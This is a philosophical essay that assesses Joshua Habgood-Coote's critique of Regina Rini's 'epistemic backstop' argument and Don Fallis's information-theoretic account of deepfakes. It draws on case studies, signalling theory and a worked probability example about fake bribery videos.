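# Joshua Habgood-Coote's critique of Regina Rini and Don Fallis on deepfakes

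## The dispute, and Rini's argument that recordings keep testimony honest

A deepfake is a recording fabricated or altered with machine learning, typically a video that puts one person's face or voice onto another's. Philosophers disagree about how badly deepfakes will damage people's ability to gain knowledge from video and sound. Two papers framed the debate. Regina Rini, of York University in Toronto, argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that deepfakes threaten the trust people place in one another's word. Don Fallis, of Northeastern University, argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (online in 2020, in print in 2021) that they reduce the information videos carry. Joshua Habgood-Coote, an epistemologist at the University of Leeds, replied in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (*Synthese*, March 2023). He responds mostly to Rini and uses Fallis as a contrast,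 with little criticism of him.

Habgood-Coote's wider target is a view that he pieces together from journalism, legal scholarship and philosophy, and calls the Epistemic Apocalypse narrative. It combines three claims:

- Deepfakes will have terrible effects on the practices by which people gain and share knowledge.
- Deepfakes have no historical precedent.
- The solutions to deepfakes are technological.

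Rini only partly fits this description. She does predict serious harm, though with hedges. She knows that people have doctored photographs for a century, and gives four reasons for thinking that deepfakes pose a different threat from Photoshop. But she doubts that detection software will solve the problem. Fakers can train their programs against the detectors, and even if a detector were reliable, corrections rarely spread as far as fakes or convince people as readily. Habgood-Coote misreads her when he cites the page where she raises these doubts as an example of the hope that more technology will ease the problem.

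Rini and Habgood-Coote also use the word "deepfake" differently. Rini means a fabricated recording, while Habgood-Coote means any video produced using both a recording technology and a deep learning system (the kind of machine learning behind most current AI). His definition includes videos that convince nobody, accurate videos and videos made to amuse. He accepts the odd result that a picture from a camera whose autofocus uses deep learning is also a deepfake, because the obvious alternative, reserving the word for fakes meant to deceive, would exclude famous examples such as the clip in which Barack Obama appears to speak the comedian Jordan Peele's words. Dan Cavedon-Taylor, a philosopher at the Open University, also warns against tying the word to deception in his survey *Deepfakes*, since a charity used the technology in 2019 to have David Beckham deliver an anti-malaria message in nine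 languages. The choice of definition matters little to the dispute with Rini, because she worries that people will come to know that any recording might be fabricated, and they can know this whatever the harmless cases are called.

### What recordings do for testimony

Testimony, in the philosophical sense, is someone's telling us that something is so, taken as a reason to believe it. Nobody has time to check more than a small part of what they know, so people accept what others tell them by default, and hold back only when they have evidence against the claim or the speaker. Philosophers have long disputed whether this default needs support from something more basic, and Rini leaves the question open. She thinks the practice is reasonable largely because people can enforce its norms. A speaker who tells you something implies that she is sincere (she means it) and competent (she knows what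 she is talking about). Anyone who often breaks these norms gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot, and fear of that gives even people without much good will a reason to comply. Rini's example is Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who admitted to a congressional committee in 2019 that he had passed on falsehoods for his client. When a congressman pointed out that Cohen had called Trump a cheat and asked what he would call himself, Cohen answered "a fool."

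Her own contribution is the claim that recordings help to enforce these norms. She calls this role the epistemic backstop.

Rini argues that recordings keep testimony honest partly through what she calls acute correction, in which a recording shows that something people have already said is false. In 1974 President Richard Nixon denied for months any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial to the public. But Nixon had installed a secret recording system in the Oval Office, and a tape from June 1972 captured him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. His closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, since he only ever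 heard his own voice through his body, but he too had to resign.

Recordings can also clear up honest confusion among witnesses. Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination let investigators check many conflicting eyewitness accounts against a recording. Rini cautions in a footnote that even a genuine recording can mislead people who rely on it too heavily. On one later theory, the investigators went wrong because they assumed that the film covered all the shots, when the first came before Zapruder had switched on his camera.

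The other part of the backstop is passive regulation. People know that a camera or phone may have recorded an event, which gives them a reason to describe it accurately. Rini's best case involves no actual recording. In May 2017 Trump fired the director of the FBI, James Comey, who said he was fired in retaliation for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations. Comey and the press called for the tapes, and a month later Trump said he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey. Rini explains that this was reasonable because a director of the FBI knows about Nixon's tapes, and someone who thinks his conversations with a president may have been recorded has a strong reason to tell the truth about them.

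Rini thinks passive regulation is the more important of the two, though it is also where she has the least evidence. She suspects that false and careless testimony has declined significantly since recording became widespread, but she cites no measurement. The Comey affair shows how onlookers judged one witness, which doesn't establish that witnesses in general have become more truthful. Most people also do not expect anyone to record them at home, so Rini allows that the backstop may cover only testimony about public events. That is still a large category, which includes what a passer-by says about a scene in the street, where CCTV or a stranger's phone may have been running.

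### Distrust, more than deception

Rini imagines Nixon replying that the voice on the tape was not his and that his enemies had made the tape with VoCo. This tool, which researchers at Princeton and Adobe presented in 2017, alters recorded speech when the user retypes the transcript. Nobody would have found Nixon's claim plausible in 1974. Writing before the 2020 American election, Rini then imagines a tape from late in the campaign on which Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence, and which he calls a deepfake. Although she is no admirer of Trump, she says that she would have serious doubts about the tape, because many people would have had a motive to fake it whether or not he had colluded.

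Rini calls such an episode a "backstop crisis", a public dispute in which somebody can plausibly dismiss as fake a recording that ought to settle the matter. Her argument doesn't depend on how the dispute ends. Experts will offer rival analyses of a blink or a lip movement, opinion will split along party lines, and everyone will learn that even an authoritative recording can be challenged and start to wonder about the next one. Rini worries less that deepfakes will fool people than that all recordings will slowly lose their authority. Speakers who can always dismiss a recording as a deepfake have less reason to be careful, and their listeners have less reason to believe them. She suggests that within a few years people may have little reason to trust the testimony of strangers.

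The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this gives the guilty. Rini adds that this also affects testimony, including testimony that no recording ever contradicts.

Rini was thinking five or ten years ahead, and in 2020 she said that deepfakes were not yet entirely convincing. By 2025 Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, described competently made ones as near-indistinguishable from genuine recordings. Disputes of the kind she imagined have also taken place, one of them before her paper appeared. In late 2018 opponents of Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, who had not appeared in public since a stroke, said that a video of him was machine-made. It was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. More recently, the fact-checkers Dubawa reported that a viral video involving a Nigerian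 lawmaker had divided commenters. Some called it an AI fake and blamed the opposition, while another implied that the lawmaker was defending a lie. A denial can be useful even if it fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on trials before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who answers a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. Even if the judges don't believe him, he can delay the case and force an expensive dispute between experts.

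So backstop crises do happen, but none of these cases is evidence on whether they lead to careless testimony. A politician who disowns a genuine video has exploited doubt about recordings. Rini's prediction also requires that he, or anyone else, now lies more freely because that excuse is available, and nobody in these stories set out to measure that.

### Why a photograph can overrule a painting

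To explain why a recording should have the authority to overrule a witness, Rini draws on philosophers who had asked how photographs differ from drawings and paintings. Kendall Walton proposed in 1984 that photographs are transparent, meaning that someone who looks at a photograph of a dead relative literally sees the relative, much as someone with a telescope sees a distant ship. One of his reasons, as Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin explain in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, is that how a photograph looks depends on how things were. If the relative had been smiling instead of frowning, the picture would have come out different. Many philosophers are reluctant to accept that we literally see the dead in photographs, and Walton himself was not making a point about knowledge. Rini doesn't need a claim as strong as Walton's, and two later writers supply a weaker one that is enough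 for her argument.

Robert Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, argues that traditional photography, when everything works as it should, shows only what was really so. A reporter's sketch of a courtroom may also be accurate, but its accuracy depends on what the reporter believed was there. If he mistakes a woman for a man, or hallucinates an extra stenographer, the error goes into the picture. A photographer chooses the scene, the angle and the moment, and someone may choose how to develop the film, but nobody's beliefs about the scene determine what the film records. The argument depends heavily on everything working as it should, which Hopkins explains through norms for each stage of the process, including some for how people act.

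Cavedon-Taylor (2013), in *Photographically based knowledge*, draws the contrast in the form Rini uses, arguing that photographs are sources of perceptual knowledge and handmade pictures are sources of testimonial knowledge. Someone who forms a belief from a painting relies on the painter's skill and honesty, as she would on a speaker's. His later survey quotes Richard Moran on the same difference. A photograph keeps all its value as evidence even if we learn that the photographer is not offering it as a true record, whereas a speaker's words count as a reason for belief because the speaker is presenting them as true.

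Rini's example is an 1857 painting by Leo von Klenze of the Temple of Concordia at Agrigento in Sicily. She had been to Agrigento, and when she saw the painting in a Berlin museum, it seemed wrong in a way she couldn't identify. Later she looked up a photograph and saw that Klenze had changed the positions of the temple and the city for the sake of the composition. No visitor could have had his view. The gallery's text also said that he had manipulated the perspective, so Rini had some testimony to support her conclusion. But she trusted the photograph over the painting because she knew that Klenze's taste had shaped his picture, and that nobody's taste had shaped the photograph to the same extent. She thinks the same is plausibly just as true of video and sound recordings.

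### The argument in steps

Habgood-Coote restates Rini's case with a distinction of his own. Personal knowledge relies only on oneself, through perception, memory or inference. Interpersonal knowledge relies on one other person, and testimony is the central example. The argument that he finds in her paper goes like this:

1. Video now gives perceptual knowledge, which needs no trust in whoever made the video.
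2. Only a source independent of testimony can serve as a check on testimony.
3. Once people know about deepfakes, a viewer must either trust the maker of a video or reason about how likely it is that the video is a fake.
4. So video can no longer serve as a check on testimony, and the backstop fails.

Recordings would then be worth about as much as paintings as evidence, and only as reliable as the reputation of whoever made them. Fallis drew the same comparison in 2019, when Axios interviewed him and Rini for *Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, though his argument depends on how much information a video carries. Habgood-Coote objects mainly to step 1. He thinks knowledge from video has always involved what Sanford Goldberg calls diffuse reliance, which is dependence on a whole social practice working properly.

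This is a fair summary of Rini, but her text is looser and in places more careful. For example, when she first states her thesis, she says that awareness of possible recording provides a "quasi-independent check" on reckless testifying. She does not always keep the "quasi" (she calls the Zapruder film "an independent check"), and she does write that recordings could not correct or regulate testimony if they were just another source of it, which is close to step 2. But when she explains why recordings suit this role so well, she appeals to their greater weight as evidence, saying that perceptual evidence has "a stronger presumptive authority" than testimony. Weight comes in degrees, so if weight is what matters, a video might lose some of it and still be good enough to correct a lying witness, and step 4 would follow only if the loss were large.

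She also expects the change to be slower than step 3 suggests. She predicts that a succession of backstop crises will gradually transform the public's attitudes, and that awareness of deepfakes alone will not. She admits that her claims about the consequences are "speculative and somewhat vague".

There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4, though it lies more in Habgood-Coote's reconstruction than in Rini's own argument. Habgood-Coote counts inference as personal knowledge, so a viewer who works out for herself that a video is probably genuine is not relying on its maker. It is unclear why she could not then use her conclusion to check what a witness says. In her main text, Rini discusses only recordings sinking to the level of testimony. The inferential alternative comes from Cavedon-Taylor, in a passage she quotes in a footnote. An added premise could close the gap: people who estimate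 the odds of fakery will depend heavily on what experts and news organisations tell them, and will disagree about the video whenever they disagree about those sources. This seems likely and fits the partisan deadlock Rini describes, but neither she nor Habgood-Coote states it.

### Transition costs

Rini thinks relying on recordings has been reasonable, even if it soon stops being so. She considers the objection that skilled fakers with time and money could produce convincing videos long before machine learning, so perhaps people should never have trusted recordings so much, and deepfakes will help them break a bad habit. She replies that this requires "an implausibly Spartan epistemology", one that admits only near-infallible sources and would make people give up a great deal of useful evidence.

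Rini's second reply is that even if the world would be better off without its reliance on recordings, getting there would have what she calls transition costs. Nobody now alive in the developed world remembers a time before recording, and people have built their norms of telling and believing around it. People in the nineteenth century had norms for testimony without recordings, but no one today has had a lifetime's training in them. People who suddenly had to rely on those norms might become too credulous, or paranoid. Rini also doubts that the norms would work in a world of instant global communication. Nor did they serve everyone well, since others often refused to take the word of members of marginalised groups. Smartphone videos of police violence against Black Americans have since given some members of these groups a way to confront a disbelieving public, and Rini worries about losing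 it.

This reply relies much less on the theory of knowledge than the four steps do. It requires only that people have organised their habits around recordings and might have to change them quickly, whether or not a video gives perceptual knowledge and however independent of testimony it is. Even if a critic showed that trusting a video was always a way of trusting other people, changing those habits would be just as difficult. A stronger objection would be to show that people have already coped with a similar change.

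## Whether trusting a video means trusting people

Habgood-Coote mainly objects to Rini's first premise, that video gives perceptual knowledge and so requires no trust in whoever made it. He agrees that a viewer need not trust the person behind the camera, but denies that she therefore relies only on herself. Not all knowledge is personal or interpersonal, because people often learn things by relying on a group whose members they could not name.

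### Why Photoshop did not ruin photographs

He takes this idea from two philosophers. The first, Dominic Lopes, asked in *Four Arts of Photography* (2016) why people still trust photographs when anyone can alter a digital one. Newsrooms and forensic labs have moved away from film, which survives mostly among artists. Lopes's answer, which Habgood-Coote quotes, is that manipulation is "unprofessional, and is punished" wherever photographs serve as evidence. A newspaper photographer who adds smoke to a skyline may lose her job, and readers benefit from that threat without knowing who she is.

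Habgood-Coote says in a footnote that if a well-regulated practice is what makes a picture good evidence, then some drawings are good evidence too, such as those archaeologists make of artefacts and ornithologists make of bird species. On this view, Klenze's painting misled Rini about Agrigento because landscape painters had no rule against moving a temple. A surveyor's drawing of the same ruin might have informed her as well as the photograph did.

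Rini explains the survival of photography differently. She thinks that Photoshop may already have reduced still photographs to testimony, but that this has done little harm so far because people could check photographs against video. In late 2019 a photograph went round Twitter that seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a rally, and a journalist went looking for the video, which showed something slightly less strange. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," Rini told Axios that year, and she was not sure that there was another ledge below video. Axios suggested that 3D video might be one, as it was still hard and expensive to fake.

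If Rini is right, the fact that photography survived Photoshop gives little reason to expect video to survive deepfakes, because video has no comparable backup. Neither she nor Lopes offers evidence that would decide between their explanations. If photographs of events that nobody filmed have stayed as reliable as other photographs, that would favour Lopes, though the chance that a video might turn up could deter fakers even in those cases.

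### Thermometers and photobombers

The second philosopher, Sanford Goldberg, supplies a more general theory. To work out what is special about testimony, he compared it with reading an instrument. When a friend tells you the time, she is responsible if she gets it wrong and deserves part of the credit if you form a true belief, whereas a watch can't be responsible for anything. In 2012 Goldberg leaned towards the view that someone who reads an instrument relies on nobody else. By 2020, as Habgood-Coote recounts, he had come to stress that instruments are artefacts. People design them to track some feature of the world, and they stay reliable only if people operate and maintain them properly.

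This is what Goldberg means by diffuse reliance. Another of his examples is the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now." Someone who reasons this way relies on newspapers, broadcasters and gossip together rather than on any one of them.

The theory covers thermometers, among other instruments. A mother reads 39 degrees and concludes that her child has a fever. Nobody has told her so, and she doesn't know who made the thermometer. But if the factory had stopped calibrating its products, then on Goldberg's view her belief would be unjustified, even if this thermometer happened to be right. She can't sensibly blame the thermometer, but she is entitled to hold its makers to the norms of their trade.

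In a similar case involving a photograph, a stranger wanders into the back of a wedding picture without the photographer noticing. Years later, someone looks at the picture and learns that he was there. She can't have learned this from the photographer's testimony, because the photographer had no belief about the stranger to pass on. So she doesn't need to trust any particular person about him, but she still relies on nobody having pasted him in, and on whoever put the album together not having slipped in a picture from another wedding.

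Someone who learns from a video relies in the same way on the people who operate cameras, process recordings and distribute them. In Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), a short version of the argument, Habgood-Coote treats deepfakes as a sign that these people do not fully comply with the norms of their practice. Anyone who passes off an inaccurate deepfake as real breaches those norms and so lowers the standing of the beliefs everyone else forms from video. But Habgood-Coote thinks such beliefs never had as high a standing as those formed from eyesight, since people already cut videos misleadingly, show them out of context and change their speed. Goldberg doesn't say how justified a belief is when people only partly comply, but Habgood-Coote thinks viewers can still have "some important justification" as long as the breaches are not catastrophic.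 Deepfakes would then make an imperfect practice worse without changing the kind of knowledge it gives.

### How much Rini has to give up

Rini can accept more of this than Habgood-Coote suggests. To explain Hopkins's view, she compares an 1861 oil painting of Looty, Queen Victoria's Pekingese, with an 1865 photograph of the dog. She says the photograph is roughly as reliable as seeing Looty would be, assuming that it was made "according to standard photographic norms" and that there were no "shenanigans" between the shutter and her screen. Her account therefore already includes norms. She treats them as background conditions, like the good light someone needs to see well, and not as something the viewer trusts.

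This is not obviously a mistake. Someone who reads a street sign through glasses depends on an optician and a lens factory, but most people would still say that she sees what is on the sign. If depending on others in this way kept a belief from being perceptual, many ordinary beliefs based on sight would not be perceptual either. Rini could say that video has been perceptual in the same loose sense.

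Rini's argument depends more on whether viewers have to think about the people they rely on. Habgood-Coote writes in his conclusion that deepfakes "simply make explicit our existing reliance on social practices", but "simply" understates the change. A viewer who has to ask whether people have followed the rules is in the position Rini fears, and must either trust somebody or estimate the odds that the video is fake. Having unknowingly relied on the same people before does not make the question any easier to answer.

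Moran points out that a photograph remains good evidence even if the photographer doesn't offer it as a true record. This seems at first to favour Rini. Cavedon-Taylor quotes Moran's example of a picture taken in a park, where all that matters is the camera's ability to record the scene. A timer could have released the shutter with nobody present.

This is a good argument that photographs are not testimony, which Habgood-Coote accepts. But it doesn't show that photographs are independent of other people, since a camera can record the scene only if people built it properly and left its output alone. It also matters why the photographer disowns the picture. The picture is still evidence of the scene if she was only practising her composition, but it is no longer evidence of where anyone stood if she moved a figure from one side of the path to the other. Software can make that change in seconds,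 so a viewer who hears that a picture is not a true record has to find out whether the photographer altered it.

### When people stop following the norms

Habgood-Coote argues that people can still learn from an imperfect practice. Rini's backstop requires more, because a recording has to be strong enough evidence to overrule a witness. Testimony is also a practice in which most people follow the norms and some don't. So, roughly, a video can settle a dispute only if that sort of video is less likely to be faked than that sort of witness is to lie. Habgood-Coote doesn't discuss how large that margin is or how much deepfakes reduce it.

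The thermometer is a misleading model here because thermometers go wrong for reasons unrelated to whether a particular child is ill, whereas people fake videos because of what the videos will show. Fakes may therefore be common among videos of disputed events, where people most need a check, even if nearly all videos are genuine. A used car's odometer is a better comparison. It is also an instrument, and a buyer who has never heard of tampering will read the mileage without thinking about the seller. Once she learns that sellers can wind it back, she wants to know who is selling the car. Before, she relied on odometer makers in general, and now she relies on one particular person, which is the change Rini predicts for video.

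Lopes's explanation has a related gap. Newspapers and forensic labs can dismiss people who manipulate pictures, but the recordings in Rini's best cases came from amateurs, with no employer checking their footage. Zapruder was a bystander, and Fukuda's accuser used her own phone. People could trust such recordings mostly because convincing fakes took more time, money and talent than ordinary people had. Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga, whose paper Cavedon-Taylor summarises, list the difficulty of faking alongside punishment among the things that keep photographs reliable. Deepfakes make faking easier, which weakens the main safeguard for amateur recordings.

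The norms are also becoming less clear. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* describes an online ad that the National Republican Senatorial Committee released in March 2026. An AI-generated version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, talks to the camera for a minute, using material from the real Talarico's old social media posts. A small label reads "AI Generated" and then shrinks. Habgood-Coote assumes that passing off an inaccurate deepfake as a real video breaches the norms. The committee could reply that it labelled the video and that the content was Talarico's. When a national party organisation does this openly, it is hard to tell whether it is breaking the norms or helping to change them.

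### Trusting the source

Viewers who can't count on everyone to follow the norms can still be choosy about whose videos they believe. Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, argues that the power of video as evidence never came from its content alone. People may doubt even the most realistic footage if it comes from a dubious source, and may believe weak footage if they trust the source. As Cavedon-Taylor reports, Harris concedes that deepfakes may threaten the value of bare footage, and that they make work harder for news organisations, which may have to use less material from outside. Trusted channels can also be hacked, as in July 2020, when hackers promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than a hundred others. But Harris points out that getting a video onto a trusted channel is harder than making a deepfake, and that better security could make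 it harder still.

Habgood-Coote remarks in a footnote that, from Rini's point of view, replies of this sort effectively concede that deepfakes have changed the status of video. He is right, and Harris comes close to saying so in a note, where he allows that video has arguably been a source of perceptual knowledge and that what survives may be some videos' ability to give testimonial knowledge. This is much like the future Rini described to Axios, in which people can rely only on the messenger's reputation.

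Harris later took a harder line in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, calling the supposed move from perceptual to testimonial knowledge "an oversimplification". People could always change a video's speed, use a lookalike or misrepresent the context, so viewers always had to consider where footage came from. This directly challenges Rini's first premise and brings Harris close to Habgood-Coote, though Harris focuses more on particular sources and Habgood-Coote on the practice as a whole.

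The difference matters in a case like Fukuda's, where the reporter who released the recording was also his accuser. If the recording had been only as credible as she was, it would have added little to her word against his. Instead, it ended his career. Diffuse reliance can explain this, because people knew that faked phone recordings were rare and did not first have to decide whether she was honest. Harris's proposal helps the evening news more than it helps her, or an unknown bystander who films police violence, unless an organisation with a reputation vouches for the footage.

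### Trusting the machine

Oliver Laas, in a 2023 paper that Cavedon-Taylor also summarises, argues that people can trust the technology itself. Someone who presses a button without a second thought trusts the machine to start and is not thinking of its designers. As evidence, Laas cites the anger and disappointment people direct at artefacts that fail them. He argues that deepfakes destroy this trust, so people can no longer believe by default what a recording shows. He agrees with Rini that the harm is serious, but his explanation does not depend on whether video gives perceptual knowledge.

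The anger is weak evidence because people also get angry at printers, and that has more to do with their feelings than with what makes it reasonable to rely on a printer. Goldberg's theory is about what makes reliance reasonable, so he and Laas could both be right. Viewers may feel that they trust the camera, while their justification for trusting it comes from what engineers and editors do.

Laas thinks trust could recover with the help of a blockchain, a tamper-proof ledger that no single party controls. It would log who had access to a recording and whether anyone interfered with it. But people would have to design and run the ledger, so viewers would again be relying on a practice. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) point out in *Deepest Fakes* that someone can defeat checks on the recording device by playing a deepfake on one screen and filming it with another device. The ledger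 could then contain an accurate record that nobody had altered the resulting file, even though the footage was fake.

### Whether testimonies can check one another

If Rini is right and video does sink to the level of testimony, then by her second premise it could no longer keep testimony honest. Habgood-Coote doubts this too, in a footnote. He reads Rini as holding that videos have become, through historical accident, the foundation for regulating testimony. But he suggests that people may calibrate different testimonies against one another, with none of them as the foundation. If so, he writes, "it would not be such a disaster" for video to become one more kind of testimony.

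This is a good objection to the premise as it stands. Testimony can be a check on a liar as long as it is independent of the liar. For example, if two strangers separately report the same number plate, they can expose a driver who denies having been there.

Courts do something similar all the time. Diamantis and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, ask what would happen if deepfakes cost nothing to make and nobody could identify them by examining the recording. They call these "deepest fakes" and think the remedies philosophers have proposed would fail against them. But they argue that courts would be no worse off than those of the early twentieth century, when oral testimony, paintings and photographs were all easy to falsify. Each side could challenge the other's evidence, and jurors would see a recording and also hear about its context. Diamantis and colleagues expect jurors,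 and eventually the public, to become better judges of recordings.

Agreement between sources is weak evidence, however, if one person could have produced them all. Harris describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Barry Stroud in which a man wakes up in a locked room full of televisions. He can check whether the screens agree, but he can't be sure from this what is happening outside. Harris adds that generative AI could in principle produce many consistent videos of an event that never took place. It could also write matching eyewitness posts.

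So mutual checking works only if people can establish that the reports come from different witnesses. A court can summon and question those witnesses, but someone looking at a social media feed usually can't. Expertise may not help much either. In Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, someone who works on social epistemology describes being taken in by two fakes in December 2025. One was an image of Trump using a walker, which the writer learned was fake only by chance.

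## Fallis's account, and whether the harm is one of kind or degree

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry. His argument doesn't depend on whether video gives perceptual knowledge. He complains that Rini does not explain how deepfakes undermine the norms attached to recordings. This is only partly fair, since she describes in her account of backstop crises how people would come to trust recordings less. But she says little there about how much less they ought to trust them, which Fallis offers a way to measure.

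### Coral snakes and their mimics

The measure comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who developed it partly to describe how animals signal to one another. Suppose that R is a signal and S is a state of the world. R carries the information that S if and only if

P(R|S) > P(R|not S)

To carry information about S, the signal R has to be more likely when S holds than when it doesn't. Cavedon-Taylor points out that this account, unlike its rivals, allows a signal to carry more or less information. The amount depends on the likelihood ratio, P(R|S) divided by P(R|not S). Fallis assumes that the more information a signal carries, the more reliable it is as evidence.

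His example is the coral snake, which is venomous and has red, yellow and black stripes. Where no other snake looks like this, the stripes give a predator excellent evidence of venom. But some harmless king snakes have very similar stripes. If they become common, the stripes become weaker evidence, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. The evidence weakens only for predators that can't tell the two snakes apart.

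For a video, S is the event and R is a recording that seems to show it. Deepfakes leave P(R|S) roughly unchanged but raise P(R|not S), the chance of seeing such a video when the event never happened. Fallis expects some viewers to believe fakes and others to refuse to believe genuine videos. Even viewers who rightly believe a genuine video may have less justification than before.

### A worked example

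Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that people often spread rumours about ministers taking bribes, and that one rumour in ten is true. If a rumour is true, the chance that a video of the bribe turns up is 0.5. If it is false, the chance that a convincing fake turns up is 0.001 at first, and 0.05 once deepfakes are common.

Out of 1,000 rumours, 100 are true, and 50 of those come with a video. At first, the 900 false rumours produce about one fake video, so someone who sees a video can be about 98% sure that the minister is guilty. Later they produce 45 fakes, and a viewer can be only 53% sure.

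Now suppose the minister denies everything. Suppose also that all innocent ministers do this, and that half of guilty ministers do too, whether or not there is a video.

| | Few convincing fakes | Many convincing fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a video if he took the bribe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a video if he didn't | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 500 | 10 |
| Chance that he is guilty, given the video | 98% | 53% |
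| The same, after he denies it | 97% | 36% |

The video still carries information when fakes are common, since it raises the probability that the minister is guilty from 10% to 53%. But people can no longer use it to overrule the minister's denial, and Rini's argument requires that recordings can be used this way.

### Kind and degree

Habgood-Coote briefly objects that the loss of information Fallis describes is "a merely quantitative change", which doesn't really support the idea that people are losing touch with a common reality. He thinks Rini's argument would support it, because she predicts a change in the kind of knowledge that video gives. But on his own account deepfakes are one more breach of the norms of a practice, and a few pages later he describes the harm as "a quantitative downgrade". So he and Fallis agree that the harm is a matter of degree but differ over how large it is,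 and neither measures it.

The worked example shows that a change of degree can be disastrous for a particular purpose. A newspaper that prints an accusation only when it is 90% sure could have relied on the video before deepfakes but can't now. Fallis seems to have expected a large loss, judging by the comparison with drawings in his remarks to Axios.

Convincing fakes must become much more common to do this much damage, though. In the example, they become fifty times as common. If they became only five times as common, the viewer could still be 92% sure of the minister's guilt, and 85% sure after his denial. They would have to become about 28 times as common before his denial brought the odds back to even. The loss also depends on what the video shows. If it shows a minister opening a hospital, which was already 90% likely, a likelihood ratio of 10 still leaves the viewer 99% sure. Deepfakes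 do the most damage to videos of unlikely events, which are the videos people most want to check.

But a change of kind need not be disastrous. Philosophers have long discussed a traveller who looks at a real barn in an area full of barn façades. She is right that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that she knows it, because she could easily have been looking at a façade. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023) applies this case to video and argues that even one sophisticated deepfake nearby can make a viewer's true beliefs unsafe in the same way. The paper discusses a theory of Duncan Pritchard's on which the risk of error depends on how easily the error could have happened, so a belief can be at risk even when error is improbable. The theory is meant to explain why someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, however long the odds.

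On a theory like this, a few deepfakes could stop viewers' beliefs from counting as knowledge. But a viewer in the left-hand column of the table would still be right 98% of the time, and it is hard to see why a newspaper should care that she doesn't strictly know. So whether the harm is one of kind or of degree is a poor guide to how bad it is.

Habgood-Coote has a better argument than the claim that the harm is merely quantitative. He considers someone who accepts that video depends on a social practice, but who says that deepfakes break its norms so badly that nobody can rely on it any more. He replies on historical grounds that people have manipulated recordings so often in the past that the same reasoning would lead to a general scepticism about recordings.

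### Why signals survive mimics

In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) argue against Fallis that the threat from deepfakes is not serious, though they accept that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry. They argue that several mechanisms keep most animal signals reliable, and that similar ones apply to photographs and videos. Coral snakes, for example, still deter predators even though many harmless snakes look like them.

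Nestlings usually beg only when they are hungry, since their parents also want them fed. Similarly, people who share family albums usually want the pictures to be accurate. A funnel-web spider shows a rival its weight by shaking the web, and it can do little to seem heavier. A Polaroid is also hard to alter because of how it works. A peacock's tail uses energy and makes the bird less agile, which weak birds can't manage, and a convincing fake photograph has usually taken more time and skill to make than a genuine one. Rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and fails to call the others, much as newspapers punish photographers who cheat.

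The argument that convincing deepfakes are hard to make has aged worst. In 2022 Atencia-Linares and Artiga could say that making one took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, a lot of good footage and two people who looked fairly similar. People can now make a realistic video by typing a description. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledge that the signal could lose its force if faking became as easy as honest recording, though they think other mechanisms would also have to fail first. But one of those mechanisms, common interest, is already missing where Rini most needs recordings to work, since Nixon and the investigators did not both want an accurate record.

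Their second argument is that people may do well to trust videos even if most are fake. If a bee loses only a little time by visiting a flower without pollen, but misses a meal by skipping a full one, it should keep visiting flowers. Likewise, if most deepfakes showed cats in funny situations, trusting videos would still be beneficial on average, despite leading to some false beliefs about cats. But people don't have to adopt one policy for all videos. Someone can sensibly believe every cat video she sees and still have no idea whether to trust the video of the minister. Averaging the two hides how harmful it would be to be wrong about him.

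They also point out that fakes depend on trust. A harmless snake gains nothing from its stripes once predators ignore them, so mimics and honest signallers tend to settle into a stable balance. This is a good reason to think that videos will always carry some information, but not that they will carry enough to outweigh a liar's word, since the balance could settle at 53% as well as at 98%. The comparison with snakes also leaves out one motive for making deepfakes. According to Cavedon-Taylor, Fallis starts from people who make them to sow doubt about genuine reports. The liar's dividend has no counterpart among snakes, because no snake benefits when predators ignore stripes.

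Atencia-Linares and Artiga are more convincing when they say that Fallis needs a further argument. A loss of information is compatible with many futures, some of them harmless, so he has to show that the dangerous one is likely. He can't show this with his measure alone, because it doesn't predict how many fakes people will make.

### Which deepfakes count

In *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, Sorell (2022) objects that Fallis treats all deepfakes alike, as if each one made videos in general slightly less reliable. He imagines a popular documentary that uses a deepfaked Franklin Roosevelt to act out things Roosevelt really did. Copies might become as common as genuine photographs of Roosevelt without misleading anyone about what he did. Sorell also argues that a deepfake on a server in Antarctica would not do much harm to a viewer in London, and that any number of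 deepfakes of a minor Moldovan television actor would not harm someone who has never heard of him.

These are good examples, but Fallis's measure can accommodate most of them. The documentary shows events that happened, so it doesn't raise the chance of seeing such a video when the events didn't happen. The Moldovan fakes don't affect the probability of a fake about the minister. Sorell shows that people should apply the measure to one sort of claim at a time, and that remarks about "videos in general" are too sweeping.

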